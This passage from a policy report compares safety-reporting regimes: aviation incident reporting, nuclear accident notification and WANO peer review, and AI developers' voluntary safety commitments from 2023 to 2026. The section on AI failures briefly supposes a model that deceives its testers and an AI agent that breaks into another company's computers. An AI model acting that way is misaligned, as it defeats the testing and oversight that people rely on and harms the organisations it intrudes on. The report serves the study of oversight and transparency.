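The immunity is therefore narrower than it was in 1975, but names are much better protected. Governments use the biological weapons forms to report on themselves, whereas ASRS takes reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others who were there. These people have more to fear from being identified than a government does.

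### What happens to a report

In aviation, accidents involve death, serious injury or major damage, while incidents are less serious and include near misses. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes reports of incidents and of hazards that have not yet caused one. Pilots can file online, on paper or through an airline's reporting programme. Each form has a strip at the top for the sender's name and contact details.

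NASA date-stamps each report. Two analysts read it within five working days and group it with any other reports of the same event. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the staff as experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. Many are retired, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time. If a report describes a hazard that needs prompt attention, the analysts write an alert. They also choose some reports for fuller analysis and may telephone the sender to ask what happened.

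The analysts then delete anything that could identify the people involved and return the strip to the sender as proof of filing. NASA keeps no copy of the strip and destroys the original report. The remaining anonymous account may go into a public database. The FAA knows of no breach of confidentiality since NASA took over.

The sender gets two kinds of protection. First, the FAA may not ask NASA for the report or use it as evidence, unless it concerns an accident or a crime, in which case NASA passes it to the authorities with the names still on it. Second, the FAA waives the penalty for some violations that it learns of in another way. If a pilot strays into closed airspace by mistake and a controller sees it on radar, the FAA can still investigate and record a violation. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot produces a strip showing that he or she filed a report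 within ten days and none of the exceptions applies. A recorded violation in the previous five years rules out the waiver, so a pilot can rely on it about once in five years, though there is no limit on how many reports a person may file. Proposals for a "safe harbour" for AI developers follow the same principle.

These rules reward prompt reports of honest mistakes without letting people excuse deliberate violations. They also give a pilot little reason to wait and see whether anyone noticed, because the ten-day reporting deadline may well have passed by the time the FAA writes to say it has opened a case.

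### Reports, alerts and corrections

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and now receives more than 10,000 in most months. NASA's anniversary newsletter, *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), gives a total of more than 2.3 million reports. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a September 2025 filing, gives a figure of about 126,000 reports a year, 85% of which airlines forward from their own programmes. Processing all the reports costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 each.

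NASA has issued just over 8,150 alerts since 1976, about one for every 280 reports. It has no authority to order a correction, so it sends each alert to whoever can make one, such as an airport, a manufacturer or an office of the FAA. According to Charles Billings, one of the system's founders, NASA sent out 130 alerts in the system's first quarter and received 108 replies, and in 70 cases the recipients were taking action.

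One alert from 2023 concerned a radio beacon called Gipper, where aircraft sometimes circle while they wait. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed them circling in different directions. According to NASA, an FAA office confirmed the discrepancy, told the controllers in Chicago, and expected the charts to be corrected by 5 October. This was a small error, similar to the one at Dulles, where pilots and controllers had understood the same approach differently.

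NASA says that ASRS reports also contributed considerably to a larger change, the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which forbids airline crews to chat or do unrelated work during critical phases of a flight. The claim is plausible because pilots' own accounts are a good source on distraction, which a flight recorder may not capture. But the rule also drew on other evidence, and the chart correction is easier to trace to a single alert.

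### Sharing findings between countries

ASRS is an American system. Britain set up its own confidential programme in 1982, Canada in 1985 and Brazil in 1997, and the programmes' operators have exchanged experience through an international group since 1989. Accident investigation has a more formal basis in rules that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, publishes as annexes to the Chicago Convention of 1944.

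Annex 13 covers accidents and serious incidents. Its sole objective is prevention, and it leaves blame to the courts. The country where a crash happens leads the investigation, through a body independent of its aviation regulator. The countries that registered, operated, designed and manufactured the aircraft each have a right to send a representative with advisers. IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the international pilots' federation, sets out the timetable:

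- a preliminary report within 30 days for accidents that attract heightened public attention;
- a draft of the final report to the participating countries, which normally have 30 days to comment, with any comments that the investigators reject attached to the final version;
- a public final report within 12 months if possible, or else a progress statement on every anniversary;
- a standard data record to ICAO, so that others can compare the event with similar ones.

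A government cannot easily control the account of a crash on its own territory, because it must admit foreign experts who have different interests and can put their disagreements on record. A crash investigation is therefore closer to a Stockholm inspection than to a biological weapons declaration.

In practice, many governments miss the deadlines. The airlines' trade association, IATA, estimates that only 48% of accidents since 2018 have a published final report, a figure cited in CAPA's *ICAO updates accident investigation framework to address conflicts of interest*. The law firm DAC Beachcroft argues that an unpublished report may itself be a safety failure, because manufacturers and other airlines cannot act on its recommendations. A country also has a conflict of interest when it has to investigate a crash that its own forces may have caused. ICAO (2026) announced changes to Annex 13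 in March to deal with such cases. Thormodur Thormodsson, presenting them for ICAO, listed options such as handing the investigation to another country or inviting outside observers. The changes apply from November 2028.

Annex 19 deals with safety data more generally, including voluntary reports. Governments must protect these reports and the people who make them, and may not use the reports to discipline, sue or prosecute anyone. There are exceptions for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and crime, and when an authority decides that the benefit of releasing the information outweighs the harm to future reporting. An amendment that strengthens the provisions on sharing safety information has applied since 26 November 2026.

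ICAO standards bind a country unless it has declared that its own practice differs from them. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) describes this as conditional binding force and notes that countries are often late in declaring their differences. Still, a country that openly opts out tells the others what to expect, which is the main purpose of a confidence-building measure. Singapore has used aviation as a comparison for sharing AI incidents between countries.

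### Does reporting make flying safer?

Report counts alone cannot show whether near misses are becoming more or less common, because the counts also depend on how often pilots report them. Suppose pilots have 1,000 near misses in one year and report 10% of them, then have 800 the next year and report 20%. Reports rise from 100 to 160 even though near misses have fallen by a fifth.

The number of reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and the mix of people filing them, have changed for reasons that had little to do with danger per flight. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Air traffic controllers' share of reports rose from about 1% to about 10% after the FAA gave them a new reporting programme, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

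Interpretations of the counts also tend to be favourable. When reports surged in 2023, NASA called it a sign of a "healthy safety culture" (AVweb, *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*). When a programme for smaller operators received fewer reports in 2025, its managers at the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) listed better safety among the possible reasons. They also said that fewer employees might be taking part, which AIN (2025) considered the more likely explanation. The counts cannot reveal a decline in safety if every rise is attributed to a healthy culture and every fall to safer flying.

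The mix of reports may be more informative than the total. ACSF (2026) found that reports of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude or coming too close to other traffic made up 31 to 33% of its reports in each of three years, even as the totals changed. But the mix depends on who reports. The immunity gives people an extra reason to file when somebody else may have seen the mistake, so errors nobody else could notice are probably under-represented. NASA acknowledges that the reports are not a representative sample and does not verify those in its public database.

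The system's effect on accidents is just as hard to isolate, and NASA itself describes the number prevented as "unknowable". The crash of Flight 514 led to several reforms at about the same time. The FAA gave airlines until December 1975, four months before ASRS opened, to install ground-proximity warning systems, which sound an alarm when an aircraft gets too close to terrain. It also changed the approach procedures and gave controllers an automatic altitude warning. The FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* credits the cockpit alarm and its successor with helping to cut crashes of this kind from one in three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million. Some of that improvement may be due to reporting, but nobody ran the same airspace without it for comparison.

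The best evidence for near-miss reporting comes from individual cases in which a report led to an alert and the alert led to a correction. These cases show that the system finds real hazards and that people fix some of them. The number of lives saved is much less certain, but the system costs about $3 million a year, so it would not need to prevent many accidents to be worthwhile.

### Lion Air, October 2018

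A crew can also report a near miss without anyone understanding it in time. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX took off from Bali for Jakarta. Mechanics had just replaced a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the replacement read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall that was not happening. Then software called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew eventually switched off the electric motor that moves the horizontal tail, adjusted the tail by hand, and flew on for about an hour and a half to Jakarta.

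The captain reported in the maintenance log that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed and that a warning light had come on. In a separate electronic report to the airline, he wrote that an automatic trim system had been running in the wrong direction, and guessed that the faulty airspeed was the cause. He could not name the actual cause, MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. The log did not mention the shaking control column or the switch that had saved the flight. Mechanics in Jakarta worked on the faults he had listed, ran tests, found nothing wrong and released the aircraft.

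The aircraft took off again the next morning as Flight 610, with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The gaps in the log had left the mechanics and the second crew without the information that would have helped them most, and Indonesia's investigators listed those gaps among the contributing factors in their 2019 final report.

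The flights were only a few hours apart, so even an excellent national reporting system would probably have been too slow. The FAA had more time after the crash but, as with Flight 514, did not do enough about the warning it had received. Within ten days, Boeing and the FAA had warned airlines worldwide about faulty sensor readings and explained how to switch off the trim motor. In December 2018 an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Regulators grounded the fleet only after MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

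### Why people report

Removing names from reports protects people in aviation because so many of them do similar work. A report of a misread chart at a busy airport could have come from any of hundreds of crews. If the world had only five airlines, each flying an aircraft of its own design, the technical details would often identify the company.

Airlines can also learn from each other's mistakes because they use common equipment. United and TWA competed for passengers, but their pilots used the same airports and followed instructions from the same controllers, so a warning from one airline was useful to the other. Sharing it would have done United little commercial harm, since the warning contained nothing about fares or routes.

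The voluntary scheme also depends on compulsory rules. Pilots would have less reason to file reports if the FAA could not suspend their licences, because its promise not to punish them would mean nothing. Annex 13 requires countries to investigate accidents, so investigations of the most serious events do not depend on voluntary reports. The FAA can also require changes based on what it learns, as it did with the ground-proximity alarm.

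Aviation has been less successful at getting manufacturers to be candid. Boeing found in 2017 that an alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work on most of its MAX aircraft, but it did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, the aircraft's flight-control software. The FAA had relied on Boeing's own description of that software. Immunity for an honest mistake does little to encourage disclosure when a full account could delay a product worth billions of dollars.

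ASRS also does little to show whether a particular airline is careful, because NASA removes the details that would let a reader compare airlines. In terms of the two-developer game, readers learn almost nothing about any one player from a published report. Passengers and foreign governments have to rely instead on inspectors and accident investigators, who can name the airline.

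## Accident notification and peer review in nuclear power

A country downwind of a nuclear accident can measure the radiation that reaches it. Shortly before 7 a.m. on 28 April 1986, the first worker to arrive at Forsmark, a nuclear power station north of Stockholm, set off a radiation alarm at the entrance, as did everyone who followed. According to the Kyiv Post, the staff assumed that the leak came from their own plant. By about 10 a.m. reports of high readings had reached the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection, and its emergency task force met half an hour later, according to *Chernobyl*, a report on the fallout in Sweden.

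Sweden's defence research institute already ran a network of air-sampling stations and a laboratory that could identify tiny amounts of radioactive material. Jensen and Lindhe, two officials of the radiation institute, write in *Nuclear plant safety* that both were essential for mapping the fallout and working out its composition. The mixture pointed to a damaged reactor, and the wind had come from the Soviet Union.

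Scandinavian governments asked Moscow for an explanation. For six hours Soviet officials insisted that nothing had happened, Time magazine reported. At 9 p.m. a newsreader on Soviet television read a four-sentence statement saying that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, and that a government commission was dealing with it. The reactor had exploded almost 68 hours earlier. The Soviet Union had never acknowledged a nuclear accident before, according to UPI (1986).

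Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for civilian nuclear energy, became interested in what countries should tell their neighbours after a nuclear accident when a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. They expected a treaty to take a long time, so they began with voluntary guidelines, issued the year before the Chernobyl accident. After Chernobyl they wrote the treaty in four months, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006).

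### What a state must report

The IAEA's members adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, four days after the Stockholm delegates finished their work on military inspections. It needed only three states' consent to enter into force. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway consented on the first day, and the convention took effect a month later. It now has 136 parties, including Russia, the United States, China and four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

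The treaty text, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), requires a state to notify others when three conditions hold:

- an accident involves one of the listed facilities or activities, which include reactors, fuel and waste plants, transport, medical and industrial sources, and power supplies on spacecraft;
- radioactive material has escaped or is likely to;
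- the release has crossed a border or may do so, and could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state.

The state where the accident happened must then "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the countries that the release may affect, giving the accident's nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location. It can contact those countries directly or through the IAEA, which passes the notice on to all parties. Each party must keep a contact point open around the clock.

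The state must then "promptly" provide any further information it has about the facility, the known or assumed cause, the amount, make-up and height of the release, the weather (including forecasts), monitoring results and any protective measures outside the plant. A neighbouring state can use the forecasts to decide whether to keep cows indoors or tell people to stay inside. Neither "forthwith" nor "promptly" specifies a number of hours, unlike the deadlines for Stockholm inspections.

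The convention does not require states to report nuclear weapons tests or accidents involving nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, they "may notify". Berthold Moser, an Austrian lawyer whose commentary the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency reprinted, points out that the convention does cover military reactors. He calls the omission of weapons regrettable and attributes it to the nuclear powers' refusal to accept international rules on their arsenals. India complained about the omission at the signing. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have all said that they would report weapons accidents anyway, but only as a political commitment.

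The convention is legally binding, but its conditions leave a lot to judgement. The state with the most to lose from saying yes is the first to decide whether a release is "likely", whether it "may" cross a border and whether it "could" matter on the other side. No other state can send inspectors to check. An affected country can ask for more information, but the duty to answer applies only to a state that is already providing information, so a government that denies having had an accident owes no reply under that provision. Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless a state opted out of both when it joined, as Uzbekistan did in 2025.

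Unlike in the Stockholm agreement, most of the verification comes from outside the treaty, from radiation monitors that countries run for themselves.

### A common scale for severity

People who are notified of an accident also need to understand how severe it is. Most ministers and newspaper readers would not know how serious "a release of 6,000 terabecquerels" is. In 1990 the IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency developed the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), which now also covers radiation accidents outside nuclear plants. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it.

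| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima, 2011 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Mayak, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 3 | Serious incident | Vandellòs, Spain, 1989 |
| 2 | Incident | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 |
| 1 | Anomaly | loss or theft of a weak radioactive source |

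The country where a nuclear event happens assigns its level on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. A week later the Japanese regulator gave those reactors separate provisional ratings of 5. On 12 April it rated the accident as a whole at 7.

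Conditions at the plant had not worsened in between. The regulator had better estimates of what had already escaped, as Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011) explains. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima moved to Level 7* gives the figures as 130,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 6,100 of caesium-137. (A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second.) Caesium stays in the ground for decades, so the scale's manual multiplies it by 40 to convert it to an equivalent amount of iodine:

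130,000 + 40 × 6,100 = 374,000 terabecquerels

Level 7 on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale begins at a release equivalent to several tens of thousands of terabecquerels of iodine-131, and Fukushima's release was well above that. The Japanese government estimated it at about a tenth of Chernobyl's, but both accidents are rated Level 7 because that is the highest level on the scale.

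The scale worked as intended in one respect, since the regulator published a rating, got better data and corrected the rating under the same rules. But the correction took 25 days, and outsiders had doubts much sooner. The head of France's nuclear regulator had said on 15 March that the accident was clearly a 6. The Japanese regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, which gave it a reason to prefer a low rating, although the missing data could explain the first rating equally well. A common scale makes such disagreements easy to see, but it doesn't settle who should assign the rating.

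### Peer review among operators

The convention and the scale are used once something has gone wrong. To catch weaknesses earlier, companies that run nuclear plants set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after Chernobyl. Its members report serious events to one another and inspect one another's plants.

WANO began its peer reviews in 1991, modelling them on those of an American industry body set up after Three Mile Island. According to *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003), a plant asks for a review, and a team of people who do similar jobs at other plants comes to watch its staff at work. The reviewers write down specific things that fall short of the plant's own standards or the industry's, agree on which ones matter, and group them into a report on strengths and areas for improvement. The station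 manager is the customer and decides how to act on the report. Wahlström and colleagues add that many of the staff see the visit as one more burden.

Since Fukushima, WANO has aimed to review each plant every four years, with a follow-up after two, according to WANO's *Peer review*. It also reviews company headquarters, and it scores each plant from 1 to 5 and shares the score confidentially with the chief executive.

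The public does not see the reports or the scores. Peter Prozesky, then WANO's chief executive, defended this in a 2017 interview with World Nuclear News, *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators*. He said that when reports are confidential, reviewers can be "far more aggressive and forthright" about a weak plant and staff are more willing to show them problems. After Fukushima, WANO's governors debated whether to publish and decided to explain how the reviews work but not to disclose the findings, good or bad. An outsider with a legitimate reason can see the material after signing a confidentiality agreement.

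The IAEA runs similar reviews at a government's request and usually publishes the results. Wahlström and colleagues found that publication often leads to "a quite diplomatic report", which supports Prozesky's argument. They also worried that using WANO's reviews to reassure the public would blur the reviews' purpose and make plants compete for good reports. Still, they thought some carefully chosen information could build public trust.

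The reviews are secret but still have consequences, because chief executives see how the others are doing when they meet, and nobody wants to be at the bottom of the list. The others have a strong reason to care who is, since one operator's mistake can close another's plant on a different continent. After Fukushima, Germany permanently closed eight reactors, and by May 2012 Japan had shut down all of its own, at least temporarily.

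It is hard to establish whether the reviews make plants safer. WANO says that its members' performance indicators have improved steadily since it began. American plants improved after Three Mile Island. *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) studied reductions in the risk of unplanned outages, most of which begin with an emergency reactor shutdown. But the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, attributes this improvement to many changes, including at least two resident inspectors at every site and immediate notification of serious events. Peer review began in the same period, and nobody has separated its effect from those of the other changes.

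Because of confidentiality, researchers see few peer review results and cannot easily link reviews to outcomes, as Zhou, Luo and Lee (2026) note in *Challenges and Strategies for the Standardization of WANO Best Practices*. By early 2000, only half the world's plants had hosted a review, so researchers could in principle have compared them with the other half, although the plants that volunteered first may well have been better run. Now that every plant is due for a review, researchers no longer have a comparison group.

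Fukushima is a difficult case for supporters of peer review because the plant's operator, TEPCO, had taken part in both WANO and IAEA reviews before 2011. WANO's reviewers at that time looked mainly at how people ran a plant and much less at whether its design could withstand a tsunami. WANO has since widened the reviews to cover design and preparation for severe accidents. Experienced people in the industry find the reviews useful, and their reasons are plausible, but the published evidence is limited.

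The reviews give outsiders even less assurance than the biological weapons returns, some of which are at least public. Every operating plant belongs to WANO, so membership is no better a sign of care than filing a return. The operators learn a good deal about one another, but the public has to take their word that the system is strict.

### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear fuel. The amounts were far too small to harm anyone there. But according to *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020), the release at the source was estimated at about 250 terabecquerels and was probably the largest ever from an accident at a civilian plant that reprocesses used fuel.

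The IAEA asked 43 countries in the region whether they had had an accident that could explain the radioactive ruthenium in the air, and none reported one. Weather models placed the source between the Volga and the Urals, the part of Russia where the Mayak complex reprocesses nuclear fuel. Rosatom, the state company that owns Mayak, said none of its sites had had an incident. Russian officials suggested a leak in Romania or a satellite burning up in the atmosphere, but *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, a study using 1,100 air measurements, ruled out both.

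Hopp and colleagues then measured the isotopes of ruthenium (atoms of the same element with different weights) in five air filters from Vienna. Four filters, from before and after the episode, held the natural mix. In the filter from the week of the cloud, the isotope ratios differed from the natural ones by tens of per cent. Fuel that spends years in a power reactor leaves a different mix from fuel irradiated briefly to make plutonium for weapons. The filter matched the used fuel that Mayak routinely reprocesses from a Russian type of power reactor. The release was therefore most likely a civilian accident at Mayak.

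Russia had some counterarguments. A scientist at the Russian Academy of Sciences' nuclear safety institute said that a leak at Mayak would have left contamination around the site hundreds of thousands of times above normal. An official from the Russian regulator who inspected the plant that November reported no anomalies. The institute convened an international commission, which met twice in 2018 without agreeing on a source. Measurements on site could have settled the matter, but European regulators asked about taking them and received no positive answer, according to *2017*, a statement from ENSREG, the regulators' joint group.

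Even if Mayak was the source, Russia may not have broken the convention. The convention requires a country to report a release only if it could matter for safety in another country, and Russia could argue that this one did not meet that condition. Nobody has been able to test that argument, because Russia has never admitted to a release.

The silence also made it harder for other reprocessing plants to learn from the accident. Hopp and colleagues suspect that workers reprocessed the fuel after about two years of cooling instead of the usual three, perhaps to make an unusually compact radiation source for a physics experiment in Italy. If so, other plants would want to know exactly what went wrong, which measurements from air filters in Vienna cannot show.

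### Radiation and AI failures

Suppose a government loses 4 units of money and reputation if it admits an accident, 10 if it is caught hiding one, and nothing if the accident stays secret. If *p* is the chance of exposure, the expected loss from silence is 10*p*, which is less than the loss from admitting the accident whenever *p* is below 40%. Legal duties can increase the penalty for hiding an accident, and monitoring increases *p*.

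The Soviet record fits this fairly well. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at Mayak, and most of the fallout landed inside the Soviet Union. The government did not acknowledge the accident until 1989. Chernobyl's fallout reached Sweden, and the government acknowledged that accident the same day it set off an alarm at Sweden's Forsmark plant. Monitors worked even better during a 2017 leak, but exposure harmed Russia much less because it could keep denying the leak while refusing access to the site.

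A serious failure inside an AI company is closer to the accident of 1957. If a developer discovers that a model has deceived its testers, or that someone has stolen a copy, the evidence is on the company's servers and in its employees' memories, and there is no fallout for neighbouring countries to measure. Outsiders can detect some failures. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers may leave traces there, and researchers can probe a model that is on public sale. But those traces may not show whose model it was or why it acted as it did, and outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses only internally.

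An AI version of the 1986 convention would therefore lack the monitoring that makes the original hard to ignore. A government cannot notify others of an accident it has not heard about, which is a problem for any channel between states, including the one between the United States and China. Peer review addresses this more directly because reviewers go inside the organization they are reviewing. But nuclear operators mostly sell electricity in separate markets, so they can let a foreign engineer watch a control room without losing customers. Reviewers from another AI company would see a direct competitor's most valuable secrets, and their own employer might gain from any serious weakness they found.

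## Company safety promises and public reports, 2023 to 2026

AI developers have mostly preferred to describe their safety work themselves, in promises to governments and in public reports, whereas nuclear operators let engineers from other companies into their control rooms. Four schemes have shaped these promises. The Biden White House collected the first set in 2023, and governments meeting in Seoul collected another in 2024. Since 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has run a reporting scheme that grew out of the G7's "Hiroshima Process". In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's official term for AI).

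| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Hiroshima reports, 2025 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 16 companies, mostly American | 20 companies, three of them Chinese | any AI developer that chooses to file | six American companies |
| What they disclose | a report on each major new model | a framework for handling severe risks | answers to a questionnaire | a plan for safety controls; audit results |
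| To whom | the public | the public, with more detail for home governments | the public, through an OECD website | the public gets the plan, the company's board gets the audit |
| By when | no date | February 2025 | April 2025 for the first round, then yearly | 31 December 2026 for the plan, no date for the audit |
| Who checks | nobody | nobody | nobody | an auditor that the company hires |

### Eight promises to the White House

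Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House announced the original document, but the promises in it were the companies' own. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the document as enacted by a private company.

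The companies made eight promises. They would test their models for dangerous abilities, with outside experts taking part, and share information about risks with one another and with governments. They would guard the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of unreleased models. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The companies would also reward outsiders for finding weaknesses and develop ways to mark AI-made sound and images. Finally, they would report publicly on their models, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

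Of the companies' promises, only the one on public reporting committed them to telling the public anything. The reports were to cover the safety tests, the model's important limitations, its effects on society and the results of adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Companies could leave out findings about dangerous abilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

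The July group's commitments applied only to new models more powerful than any the industry had released, and the September group's only to new models more powerful than the company's own best model. Each company decided whether its new models qualified. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card because, a spokesperson said, it was not a frontier model.

The government set up no way to monitor these promises. A year later, Melissa Heikkilä, reporting for *MIT Technology Review*, asked the seven original companies what they had done, and six replied. She found more progress on testing and on marking AI-made content than on sharing information.

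### What sixteen companies could show

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic attempt to check whether 16 companies had kept their eight promises. The researchers split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

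The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%.

| Indicator | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its model can do | 16 |
| Shares non-public information with other companies | 9 |
| Has outsiders test its model for dangers | 8 |
| Reports its safety tests | 5 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
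| Tests for all the dangers named in the commitments | 2 |

Every company described what its model could do, which also helps promote the model. Fewer than a third published the safety tests that a rival or a regulator would most want to see. Only OpenAI and Anthropic were credited with sharing information with the government, and both had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models.

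Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, while its detailed table gives 23%, with ten at zero. Palantir's full marks in the table account for the entire difference, so this looks like a late correction that was not made throughout the paper. In either version, most of the companies scored zero because they had published nothing that counted.

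A company that scored zero may still have kept its promises privately. Only the promise on public reporting required publication, and a company has good reason to keep quiet about how it protects its most valuable files. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that at least one company had met each of the security indicators in public, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves.

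High scores need just as much caution, because the researchers gave points based on companies' own documents, which they could not check. They also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions undermined those steps. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. Half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, so they automatically met the four indicators on marking such content, which added 13 percentage points to each of their scores.

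The study does at least show that companies can interpret their own promises generously. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted that as public reporting instead. Salesforce cited its programme of rewards for people who find security flaws, but did not say whether the programme covered its AI systems.

The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. OpenAI, for example, had published a long system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it signed. The July 2023 group averaged 69% and the September group 45%, and the researchers suspect that the promises already suited the first group's business better. Measuring an effect would have required scores from before July 2023 or a comparison with similar companies that never signed. As a simpler remedy for future schemes, Wang and colleagues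 suggest that each company report after six months on what it has done about each promise. These reports would be easier to compare, though readers would still have to trust the companies' own accounts.

### Thresholds at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more precise and more international. The signatories included Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Nvidia and Magic from the United States and MiniMax and 01.AI from China joined later.

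Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next full summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company had to set the thresholds at which it would consider severe risks intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and state what it would do if it failed. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or release the model. Under its framework, OpenAI, for example, puts a model in the "High" category if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological weapon, and requires strong safeguards before release.

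A threshold like this gives outsiders something definite to ask about. But the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it. Companies may also withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal more commercial secrets than the benefit to society justifies. They are supposed to share the withheld details with trusted bodies such as their home governments "as appropriate". No organisation has the job of collecting the frameworks or judging whether they are good enough.

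Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were among several companies that published their safety frameworks in the days before the Paris summit. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the deadline with a draft that applied only to unspecified future models. It promised a revised version within three months and took about six. In the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, listed twelve companies with published frameworks. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, ten at the Seoul summit and two, Nvidia and Magic, later. The other eight signatories, including Mistral, Samsung and all three Chinese companies, were not on the list ten months after the deadline.

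The silence of those eight companies is hard to interpret, although the unravelling argument implies that readers should assume the worst. Some build no models near the frontier, so they may have thought a framework pointless. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers of the most capable models give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so regulators may see more than the public does.

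California has required the largest American signatories to publish their frameworks since January 2026, so publication is no longer voluntary for them. The frameworks have also changed. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly.

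Anthropic went further in February 2026, when a new policy dropped its unilateral promise not to train more dangerous models unless its safeguards were ready for them. The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. In exchange, it promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases.

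Both companies were reasoning like developer A in the two-developer game, who holds back only if B probably will. Their changes are therefore equally compatible with a real preference for mutual restraint and with wanting to get out of their commitments. The Seoul commitments permitted the changes because each company writes its own framework and can rewrite it. As of 2026, the commitments have produced a dozen public frameworks, some of them new, but very little assurance that any of them would stop a release.

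### The Chinese commitments

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the Seoul summit itself. In December 2024, however, 17 Chinese companies signed a separate set of AI safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body with close ties to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek.

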